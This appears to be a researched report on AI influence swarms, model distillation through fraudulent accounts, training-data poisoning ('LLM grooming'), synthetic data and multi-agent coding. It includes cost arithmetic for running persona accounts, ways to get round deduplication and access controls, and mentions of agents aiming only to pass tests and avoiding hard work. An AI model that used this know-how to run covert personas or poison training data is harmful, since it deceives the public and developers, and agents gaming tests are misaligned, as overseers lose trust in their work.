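Defenders can use the same arithmetic. If a hit is worth $1,000 and each attempt costs $1.22, the attack loses money once the hit rate falls below 0.12%. At 12 cents an attempt, it must fall below 0.012%. Some basic protections can lower it that much against a particular attack. A second login check on the FortiGate devices would have made a guessed password useless on its own, however many devices the group tried.

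## Influence campaigns run through many AI personas

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, January 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn that AI could make covert political campaigns much larger and harder to detect. The article mixes documented trends with predictions. Experiments and exposed campaigns now provide evidence to check some steps in its argument.

### From copied posts to coordinated personas

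Older networks of automated accounts, or bots, mostly repeat one message. A person writes the text and sets the schedule, and the accounts post and like it until the platform's recommendation system treats the topic as popular. Platforms can catch such networks because hundreds of unrelated people almost never post the same words at the same times.

Schroeder and colleagues describe a "swarm" of AI agents that run accounts as personas, invented people with lasting identities and memories of earlier conversations. The agents share a goal but vary their wording and tone. They adjust to the replies they get, work across several platforms and need little supervision. They could also test many versions of a message and spread whichever gets the best response.

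People who run these campaigns often want to create a false appearance of consensus. People partly judge a claim by how many others seem to believe it, which is often sensible because many independent judgements can be more accurate than one expert's. But a thousand personas run by one operator represent only one judgement. Real people who believe the personas may then repeat the claim, which makes some of the apparent support genuine.

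Making a minority look like the majority takes far fewer personas in a small group than in a national debate. If 50 people comment on a local plan and 30 of them support it, 11 personas can make the opponents look like the majority. If 500,000 people comment on a national issue and split the same way, it takes more than 100,000. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to plant stories in many separate communities, where fewer personas are enough.

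The evidence for the steps in this warning is uneven:

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Models write convincing propaganda cheaply | Shown in experiments and real campaigns |
| Operators automate many accounts on several platforms | Seen in part |
| Personas coordinate and adapt with little supervision | Forecast, based on laboratory systems |
| Readers mistake the personas for public opinion | Forecast, based on research into social influence |
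| Propagandists publish masses of text for AI developers to collect | Strong signs, but the purpose is an inference |
| New models learn false stories from that text | Plausible, but hard to separate from other causes |

OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes users who invented American and Chinese immigrant personas and asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across platforms. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) covers leaked documents suggesting that a Chinese company, GoLaxy, used AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Neither case shows that the personas coordinated on their own.

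### How far conversation changes minds

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The average shifts, compared with a chat about something unrelated, were:

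| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to a charity. AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

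The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplied. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. A persona that has to pass as human faces the same limits, because a 300-word reply within a second would expose it. Such a persona would lose most of the measured advantage but could still argue about as well as a coached debating champion, and one operator could run thousands of these personas.

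The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later.

These participants had agreed to a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. The researchers built a chatbot, recruited 3,160 American voters and gave them four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them also had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

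Eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot moved support for a $1,500 monthly basic income by 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, while one open conversation moved it by 21 points. The covert effect was smaller partly because the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the covert group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage economic topics.

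The rarity of the covert argument explains only part of the difference. On a broader scale of attitudes, the estimated effect on people who did receive the argument was twice the group average, but about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The covert mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open chat. Timing may have mattered too, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately. Although the covert mentions were rare and short, users of the covert version were more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it.

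Neither experiment tested a swarm. A persona can join a discussion that is already about politics, while Velez and colleagues' chatbot had to wait for an opening. But a persona lacks the trust that people may have in an assistant they use every day, and readers can scroll past its posts. These results also leave open the central question about false consensus, which is how much more persuasive 20 agreeing strangers are than one.

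### What real campaigns produced and reached

The clearest evidence that AI raises output comes from DC Weekly, a Russian-linked website that posed as an American news outlet. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues collected 22,889 of its articles from April to November 2023 for *Generative propaganda* (2025). Until 20 September, the site mostly copied stories from other outlets. It then began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite them with a political slant, and an early rewritten article included a note naming the model.

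Daily output rose to 2.4 times the level of the site's busier period before the change, and the articles covered a wider range of topics. In a survey experiment, readers found the new articles about as persuasive as the old ones. Other things may have changed at the same time, so AI may not account for all of the increase. The extra articles probably served mainly to make the site look like a real newspaper when it published invented stories about Ukraine.

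OpenAI has since exposed campaigns that used its models for smaller tasks. Its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, covers a Russian group that ran a supposed research centre in Latin America and an Iranian group that invented seven journalists. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the centre's local employees wrote much of its published material and apparently did not know whom they worked for. According to OpenAI, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an earlier case involving a fake expert body called the International Burke Institute.

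A large output did not usually bring a large audience:

| Campaign | Output | Known reach |
|---|---|---|
| Six Chinese and Iranian networks, 2022 US midterms | 705,864 tweets | 84% of tweets got no likes |
| DC Weekly, 2023 | 22,889 articles in eight months | Tens of thousands of users repeated one false story |
| Burke Institute, 2026 | Posts and replies on five platforms | Few views per post, but related Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each |
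| Iranian journalists, 2025–26 | Nearly 100 articles, plus batches of comments | Comments got little response, but one outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers |
| Russian centre, 2026 | Fake leaked documents and audio scripts | Some claims prompted fact-checks and official denials |

DiResta (2026), the source of the tweet figures, warns in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* that evidence of effort is not evidence of impact. In the Iranian campaign, for example, mass comments attracted little notice, while seven invented journalists got articles into publications that already had readers. The Russian centre's campaign was the first that OpenAI had rated Category 5 on a six-level scale of impact, and it relied more on forgeries and real employees than on large numbers of accounts.

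*Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) reports that researchers had expected AI to make influence campaigns more sophisticated, but the campaigns observed had instead become faster and larger. The most effective campaigns may differ from those that have been exposed, though. OpenAI can monitor only its own service, so it would miss an operator who runs an open-weight model privately, and a swarm of AI personas that worked as designed might go undetected by anyone.

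### Text written for other models

Some propaganda seems to target AI models. Developers train models on text from the web, so anyone who publishes enough text there may influence the output of later models. Schroeder and colleagues call this "LLM grooming" and cite the pro-Russian Pravda network as a sign that it has begun.

*TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on building a multilingual model, reports that French officials identified more than 190 of the network's websites in February 2024, and that the network published over 3.6 million articles that year. It copied articles across many sites that were awkward to use and had few human visitors. Web crawlers are a plausible target because the sites were poorly suited to attracting readers, but no one has shown what the operators intended.

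An audit of ten leading chatbots found that they repeated the network's false stories in about a third of their answers. That share applies only to the auditors' questions. The audit also does not prove that the stories got into the models through training, because a chatbot can find a false article in a web search while answering. The claim that such stories become fixed in a model's weights therefore remains mostly a forecast.

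Volume probably matters most for obscure claims. Genuine articles about a famous event would far outnumber a million false ones, but an invented scandal may have no other coverage. Developers often remove duplicate pages before training, which limits the value of publishing identical copies. AI could get around this by rewriting each copy. If text costs $1 per million tokens, 3.6 million different articles of 1,000 tokens each would cost $3,600. Developers can also exclude known propaganda sites, as TildeOpen's developers did with the Pravda network.

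### The price of text, accounts and attention

Before language models, writing content for an influence campaign took a lot of labour. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes Russia's Internet Research Agency, whose 400 staff published almost 1,000 items a week across 470 pages, accounts and groups at the height of its 2016 campaign.

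A rough calculation shows what AI changes. Suppose a persona needs six months to become credible and writes 300 short posts a month. Reading the discussion and writing a reply takes 2,100 tokens, so at $1 per million tokens the text costs $0.63 a month. Suppose also that a usable account costs $10, and that a separate internet connection, which hides the link to the other accounts, costs $3 a month. All these prices are assumptions. The cost of one account that lasts six months then depends heavily on how many accounts the platform removes:

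| | 10% removed each month | 50% removed each month |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts bought per survivor | 1.9 | 64 |
| Cost of accounts | $19 | $640 |
| Cost of connections | $26 | $378 |
| Cost of text | $6 | $79 |
| Total | $51 | $1,097 |

If people wrote the posts at two minutes each for $5 an hour, the text would cost $441 or $6,300, far more than everything else combined. AI cuts this expense so much that making the text free would save only another 11% or 7% of the total. By contrast, better detection can raise the total more than twentyfold, and an account that survives it may still have no followers.

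Buying people's attention would cost far more than generating the conversations. Moving average opinion by 1 point in an electorate of ten million would take about 480,000 open conversations, if each had the 21-point effect that Velez and colleagues measured. At 10,000 tokens each, the conversations would cost about $4,800. Paying each person $3 for their time would cost $1.4 million, 300 times as much. If the effect faded as it did in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, only about 0.15 points would remain some months later.

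### Influence without persuasion

A campaign could succeed without changing anyone's opinion. Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University argue that Russian campaigns often try to change what people talk about (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*). Politicians may then respond to what they think the public believes.

The two researchers tracked 11 invented stories about luxury purchases by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, or his wife. Each story involved a word that people had rarely used in connection with him, such as "Cartier", so the researchers could count the posts on X that mentioned both. In the week after a story appeared, it accounted for an average of 8% of all posts about Zelenskyy.

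This is good evidence that a campaign can redirect a conversation, an effect that experiments on individual opinions would miss. But the count can include posts that deny or mock a story, and it does not measure how any politician responded. The campaign also relied on influencers who already had followers. It is therefore better evidence that a campaign can have influence without persuading people than that thousands of new personas could produce that influence.

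A swarm could produce a similar share of posts cheaply. If real users write a million posts about a politician in a week, 87,000 more would make up 8% of the total. About 1,250 personas could write them at ten posts a day each, and generating the text would cost less than $200. Anyone who judges public opinion by counting posts might be fooled, even if almost nobody read the fake ones. Officials and journalists can guard against this by relying on proper opinion polls.

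### Detecting unlikely coordination

Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to look continuously for groups of accounts whose behaviour is too similar to be independent, with public audits of the results. This method judges behaviour, so nobody has to decide which opinions are true. But real supporters of a cause also post similar things at similar times, and operators can train personas to imitate them.

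Even an accurate detector would flag many real people. Suppose a platform has 100 million accounts, of which 50,000 are personas. A detector that catches 90% of the personas and wrongly flags 0.1% of real users would flag 45,000 personas and about 100,000 people. Cutting the error rate to 0.01% would leave about 10,000 people wrongly flagged. Automatic suspension would be hard to justify at either rate, but investigators could use the flags to decide where to look.

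Investigators can also use evidence that varied wording doesn't hide. DiResta notes that platforms can see internet addresses, login patterns and devices, while outside researchers can compare activity across platforms. Many operators are also careless. *Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,646 French articles on 84 fake news sites linked to a Russian campaign, and found traces of the AI's instructions or other slips in 238 articles on 50 of the sites. One article ended with a ten-point checklist confirming that the model had condemned France's president and spoken well of Putin.

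Repetition works against the operator here, because each new article is another chance to slip. If 9% of articles contain a slip and slips occur independently, a site with 31 articles has about a 95% chance of at least one. In practice, 60% of sites had at least one, because some slips were concentrated on a few sites. However, these sites had already been exposed, and a more careful operator could have another model check every article before publishing it.

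Requiring proof of identity could stop more personas but would threaten anonymous speech. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that real-name rules endanger dissidents and whistleblowers, that millions of people have no identity documents, and that criminals can hijack verified accounts. They suggest letting people prove they are human without revealing their names to other users. That protects a dissident only if the government cannot find out whose account it is. Detecting personas by their behaviour is less intrusive at first, because platforms already hold the data, but a wrongly flagged dissident may have to identify themselves to get their account back.

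They also suggest a symbolic subscription fee. In the calculation above, a fee of $1 a month would add $9 to the cost of the cheaper persona and $126 to that of the more expensive one. That might discourage a spammer but probably not a government, and paying could reveal who an anonymous user is. Government-run AI agents that answer propaganda are riskier still, as Schroeder and colleagues recognise, because a government could use the same agents against its critics.

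Another of their proposals is a network of independent groups that share evidence about campaigns. This carries less risk to anonymous users if the groups protect those users' privacy when sharing data. It would partly restore an earlier practice, in which Twitter gave outside researchers data on the networks it removed. DiResta's former group at Stanford published more than 70 analyses of such takedowns and related campaigns between 2019 and 2024. Independent analysis matters because the number of accounts can mislead. In August 2026, X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese fake accounts, but only 200 of them were posting about American AI and energy policy.

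## Generating training data and copying models

Propagandists who publish text for AI models to train on can only hope that developers collect it. Developers also generate training data themselves, using their own models or a competitor's. They then train another model on the answers, so a large amount of inference can produce a more capable model.

### How answers become training examples

The usual method has four steps:

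1. Collect prompts, which are the questions or instructions given to a model. Problems with known answers or automatic tests are the most useful.
2. Have a model answer each prompt several times.
3. Discard the answers that are wrong or badly written.
4. Train a model on the rest. For each word or part of a word in an example, training adjusts the weights to make that continuation more likely.

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1, an open-weight reasoning model released in January 2025, on answers written by an early version of the model. Simple programs checked many of the answers, for instance by comparing a final number with the known solution. Where a fixed rule would not work, another DeepSeek model compared the answer with a reference. The researchers also removed reasoning that mixed languages or was hard to read.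 That left about 600,000 examples of reasoning, and they added about 200,000 on writing, factual questions and other subjects.

The full set had 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens each, or 4.3 billion tokens in total. Creating it cost about $10,000 in computing, or just over a cent per example. Paying people $20 an hour to write one example an hour would have cost $16 million.

DeepSeek then trained six smaller models on this set. They were versions of Meta's Llama and of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The table compares three of these students with R1 and with GPT-4o:

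| Model | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Graduate-level science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion weights | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen student, 7 billion weights | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Qwen student, 32 billion weights | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

The smallest student did three times as well as GPT-4o on competition mathematics but worse on science and programming. Half of the training examples were mathematical, so its gains may have been concentrated there. None of the students matched the teacher on these three tests.

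As a control, Guo and colleagues had the same 32-billion-weight Qwen model learn from its own attempts for more than 10,000 steps, without R1's examples. It scored 47.0% on the mathematics test, compared with 72.6% for the student trained on those examples. A model learning alone has to find the complete worked solutions that a student is given.

### A much larger data set in 2026

The teacher can also belong to another company. In its September 2026 account of misuse, Anthropic accuses Alibaba of the largest such campaign it has measured, with more than 151 million exchanges (each a request and the model's response) between May and July. Anthropic says Alibaba instructed Claude to write out its reasoning before each answer, then turned the transcripts into training examples for three versions of Qwen.

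If the responses averaged 5,000 tokens, Claude wrote 755 billion tokens for this campaign, about 175 times as many as in R1's set. Far fewer may have ended up in training, because Alibaba presumably filtered the answers. According to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

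### The accusations of February 2026

Anthropic first made such accusations in detail on 23 February 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude:

| Company | Exchanges | What it sought | What linked the traffic to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Account data that led to specific researchers |
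| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | Account data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents | Account data, shared infrastructure, timing that fitted its product plans |

MiniMax accounted for nearly four-fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek for about 1%. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of the number of examples in R1's training set, so by themselves they are weak evidence that DeepSeek's models depend on Claude. But DeepSeek used some of them to have Claude grade answers, and even a small number of accurate grades can be valuable in training.

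Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. Accounts across the whole case averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, a total that a busy programmer could easily reach.

Patterns across accounts were more revealing than individual prompts. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking for expert data analysis, which looks harmless on its own, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests in sync. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release during MiniMax's campaign.

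Outsiders cannot check the account data, and Anthropic has an interest in the case. It competes with these companies and used the accusations to argue for tighter controls on chip exports to China. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar accusation the same month, telling a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' answers.

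### What the answers would have cost

The price of 16 million exchanges depends mostly on their length. At 5,000 output tokens each and $15 per million tokens, they would cost $1.2 million:

| Campaign | Output tokens | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February report | 0.75 billion | $11,000 |
| Moonshot, February report | 17 billion | $255,000 |
| MiniMax, February report | 65 billion | $975,000 |
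| All 16 million exchanges | 80 billion | $1.2 million |
| Alibaba, May to July | 755 billion | $11.3 million |

The cost could easily be several times higher or lower. Agents often read long files, and 20,000 input tokens per exchange at $3 per million would add nearly $1 million to the total for the three companies. Stolen accounts or shared subscriptions would reduce what the companies paid.

If building a leading model from scratch costs $300 million, the $1.2 million for the answers is 0.4% of that. To copy the model, the buyer also needs a capable model to train, the chips to train it and people who know how. R1 cost $294,000 to train, including the $10,000 for the examples, but only because DeepSeek had already built the model it was trained from.

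DeepSeek says training that underlying model, V3, cost $5.6 million. In a September 2026 advisory on distillation by Chinese companies, the NSA, CISA and FBI call the figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation. On the assumptions above, even all 16 million exchanges would add only about a fifth to it. The cost of developing the teacher model, which another company paid, would be a larger omission.

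### Common practice or theft

Anthropic describes distillation as a widely used and legitimate method, and AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. Anthropic objects that competitors used false accounts and broke its terms of service. Many commentators had little sympathy. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* that Anthropic had agreed five months earlier to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries.

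China's Ministry of Commerce made a similar objection after the US agencies published their advisory. A ministry spokesperson called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that US companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies.

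At least one US company has clearly learned from a Chinese model. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, Thinking Machines used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin the later training of its model Inkling. This was legal, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit using their models' answers this way. The example counters the claim that only Chinese companies distil, but it doesn't address the complaint about false accounts.

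Sources also disagree about how much the Chinese companies gained from distillation. The US agencies call it the core of the companies' development strategy. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that answers from leading models are an efficient way to start training a model to reason, but far from the main cause of Chinese progress. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers saw a lack of evidence for US claims about that model.

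Some details in the advisory also give reason for caution. The agencies say that DeepSeek used several American models to train R1 and V3, but two of the models they list, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out months after R1 and could have helped only with later versions. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately put synthetic data into V3's first stage of training, but acknowledges that the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

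In the R1 control experiment, a strong teacher greatly improved a 32-billion-weight model, but the model also had to be good enough to learn from it. Measuring how much of a company's progress came from copying would require training the same model with and without the copied answers, because the number of exchanges with the copied model doesn't show how much they helped.

### Larger campaigns and new defences

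The reported numbers grew quickly after February. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had conducted nearly 29 million exchanges through about 25,000 fake accounts (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). The September figure of 151 million covers a partly different period. Either the campaign grew rapidly over the summer or Anthropic later linked more of the traffic to Alibaba.

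Anthropic also attributed 23 million exchanges to Moonshot between May and July, and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July, 80 times DeepSeek's total in the February report. But these counts include a new kind of traffic. Anthropic alleges that both companies secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. The counts may therefore include exchanges that were never used for training.

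This method supplies realistic prompts without extra effort, but it exposes customers' data. Some of the requests contained company secrets, working passwords and surveillance data, and the people who sent them probably did not know their requests were going to an American company.

Anthropic warns that its safeguards do not carry over to copies of its models. In its experiments, a model distilled from a leading one became more useful for dangerous biological or hacking tasks even when the training exchanges contained little about those subjects, because better general reasoning helps with almost everything. If that result holds widely, blocking only dangerous questions would not stop dangerous skills from spreading.

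The company now looks for the organisation behind a group of accounts instead of banning accounts one by one, and asks some suspicious customers for identification. Claude also gives a summary of its reasoning rather than the full text, which makes the transcripts less useful for training. The US agencies recommend going further and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. That could harm legitimate customers suspected by mistake, who would have no obvious sign that their answers were worse.

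These defences protect only closed models. Nobody needs a false account to collect answers from an open-weight model. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert expects strong open-weight models to remain popular teachers. They may also be easier to learn from, because developers can modify them.

### Bad teachers and bad filters

A student model that imitates its teacher's answers will also learn the teacher's mistakes unless they are filtered out first. Filtering can make the training examples better than the teacher's typical answers, because many attempts at a hard problem may include a few correct solutions that a verifier can pick out.

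When right answers are rare, an imperfect verifier can accept more wrong answers than right ones. Training examples from the hardest problems, from which a student model could learn the most, are therefore the most likely to be wrong.

Mathematics and programming suit this method because computers can check many of the answers. For writing, Guo and colleagues used a reward model trained to predict which response people would prefer. When they trained the student on such a model's scores for too long, it learned to produce responses that scored higher, but its performance on programming problems fell. They therefore used preference scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage.

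### Model collapse

Repeated training on unfiltered model output can do more damage than a single round. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each later model on the output of the one before it. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a passage about jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

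When each model is trained on text written by the previous one, rare material disappears first. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 documents, and a model that reproduces these frequencies writes 1,000 documents to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact, in which case the successor never learns it and can't pass it on. Each generation loses more rare material, and small errors in the common material also build up.

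The experiment mostly replaced the old data in every generation, which few developers would do. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original text, the damage was much smaller. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues added each generation's output to all the earlier data, and the models trained on it did not collapse.

They also explained the difference with a simple statistical model. If each generation replaces the data, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations, so after ten it is ten times as large as after one. If the data accumulate, generation *n* adds only 1/*n*² as much error as the first:

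**1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6, or about 1.64**

The total therefore never exceeds 1.64 times the first generation's error, no matter how many generations follow. Real language models are more complicated, but experiments on small ones showed the same contrast. Collapse is thus a risk when data is recycled carelessly, but synthetic data doesn't make it inevitable. Filtering reduces the risk further, because a verifier adds information that the model's own output lacks.

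### What a model can learn from itself

Distillation mostly moves existing ability from one model to another. DeepSeek's experiment with R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, is better evidence that running a model many times can create new ability, because R1-Zero had no teacher model. At each training step, it wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and a program scored them. Over 10,400 steps, it wrote about 5.3 million answers.

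Training then made the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. The strength of each adjustment depended on how an answer compared with the other 15:

**(answer's score − group's average score) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores**

If one of 16 answers is right, training pushes the model towards it 15 times as strongly as it pushes the model away from each wrong one. If all 16 are wrong, their scores are equal and the model learns nothing from the question. At a 1% chance of success per try, 16 tries include a right answer only 15% of the time, and at 0.01% they almost never do.

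Training raised R1-Zero's score on the mathematics test from 15.6% to 77.9%, using about $202,000 of computing. If every problem had been equally difficult, the original model would have needed about nine tries per problem and a perfect verifier to match that score. Because problems vary in difficulty, it would probably have needed many more. The trained model needs only one try and no verifier, so training replaced repeated tries (a large N) with a higher chance of success on each try (a higher p).

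The starting model may have picked up some reasoning from other models through the web pages with OpenAI answers. To test for this, Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a small Qwen model released before OpenAI's first reasoning model. The Qwen model reached 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for the version Alibaba had trained in the ordinary way, so copied reasoning can't explain the whole effect.

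But DeepSeek's early attempts with two other small models brought no meaningful improvement, so running a model many times was not enough without a capable starting model. The method also needs questions that the model sometimes gets right and a reliable way to check its answers. When these conditions are met, extra inference can produce a better model, which can then learn from harder questions in the next round.

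## Teams of agents on one project

In most of the cases so far, the copies could work independently, but agents building a single program have to coordinate because its parts must work together.

### A compiler written by 16 agents

A compiler translates the code that people write into instructions a machine can run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes an Anthropic experiment from February 2026 in which 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for C, the main language of the Linux kernel. They worked for two weeks without internet access, in nearly 2,000 sessions, and produced about 100,000 lines of code. The tokens cost just under $20,000.

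No agent led the team. Whenever a session ended, a simple loop started another, whose only record of earlier work was the code and previous sessions' notes. Each agent had its own copy of the project and claimed a task by adding a text file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control program Git forced the second to choose another. After finishing, the agent merged the others' changes into its copy, sent the result back and removed its claim. The changes often conflicted, but the agents could usually resolve the conflicts themselves.

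Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and other feedback, because unsupervised agents will work towards whatever passes the tests. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added stricter automatic checks on every change.

The tests also helped the agents divide the work, because while hundreds were failing, each agent could pick a different one. This stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, which was one giant task. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so the 16 agents achieved no more than one would have.

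Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler. His new test compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault was in the files Claude's compiler had handled, and further tests could narrow it down. The agents could then fix different bugs in different files.

The finished compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three kinds of processor, as well as several large programs and the game Doom. It passed 99% of the tests in most of the standard suites. Chris Lattner, whose work includes the LLVM compiler tools, was generally impressed with it, according to Willison (2026).

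But the compiler was not ready to replace an ordinary one. The code it produced was less efficient than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. It also relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, because its own code for that stage exceeded 60 kilobytes and the limit was 32. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, with only partial success, and new features and fixes often broke existing ones. He concludes that the project had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities, so more agents would probably not have helped much.

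### How much of a job can be divided

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the most that extra workers can speed up a job. If a share *f* of the work can be divided evenly among *n* agents and the rest has to be done in sequence, the job gets faster by a factor of:

**1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/n)**

| Share that can be divided | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | Upper limit |
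|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 90% | 5.3× | 9.2× | 9.9× | 10× |
| 99% | 9.2× | 50× | 91× | 100× |
| 99.9% | 9.9× | 91× | 500× | 1,000× |

When 90% of a job can be divided, 100 agents do it about nine times as fast as one, and no number of agents can do it more than ten times as fast. Near that limit, making more of the job divisible, as Carlini did with the kernel, helps more than adding agents.

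The share of the work that can be divided among agents also changes as a project goes on. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates a task as a network of steps, each of which can start only when the steps it depends on are finished. The number of steps ready at a given moment limits how many agents can usefully work.

Amdahl's law leaves out the time that agents spend on messages, merging and waiting for each other. Suppose each agent adds a fixed amount *c* to the length of the job, as a share of the time one agent would need. The total time is then:

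**(1 − f) + f/n + c × n**

With *f* at 90% and *c* at 0.01%, the best team has about 95 agents and finishes 8.4 times as fast as one agent. A team of 1,000 is only five times as fast as one agent, and a team of 10,000 is slower than one.

### Locks, planners and merging

The coding-tool company Cursor ran into these problems while building a web browser from scratch. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes several failed designs. In one, agents with equal roles coordinated through a shared file that only one agent could lock and change at a time. Twenty agents slowed to the output of one to three because they spent most of their time waiting. If each task requires locking the file for a third of the task's duration, total output can't exceed that of three agents, however many are running. Carlini's agents avoided this problem by claiming separate tasks.

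Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents also avoided difficult work, preferring small, safe changes when no agent was responsible for the whole project.

Cursor eventually organized its agents as a tree. A main planner divides the project and can hand parts of it to other planners. Each worker does one task on its own copy of the code and reports only to the planner that assigned the task. This needs far less communication than having every agent talk to every other agent. A tree connects a thousand agents with 999 links, while connecting every pair would take 499,500.

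Merging still caused delays. Lin first had one agent check and combine all the work, but hundreds of worker agents had to wait for it, so he removed the role. Requiring every change to be free of errors also slowed the system, because many agents rushed to fix the same small mistake. Lin decided to tolerate a low, steady rate of errors and suggests a final clean-up before release.

With this design, the browser project ran for about a week in January 2026 and produced over a million lines of code. Lin told Simon Willison in the interview *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026) that about 2,000 agents ran at once at the peak. The project used trillions of tokens, at least 900 times as many as the compiler project, to produce about ten times as many lines. The result was a working prototype, but Jonas Nelle, an engineer at Cursor, told Fortune (2026) that he would not delete Chrome for it, and Lin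 later wrote that it "fell far short of polished software".

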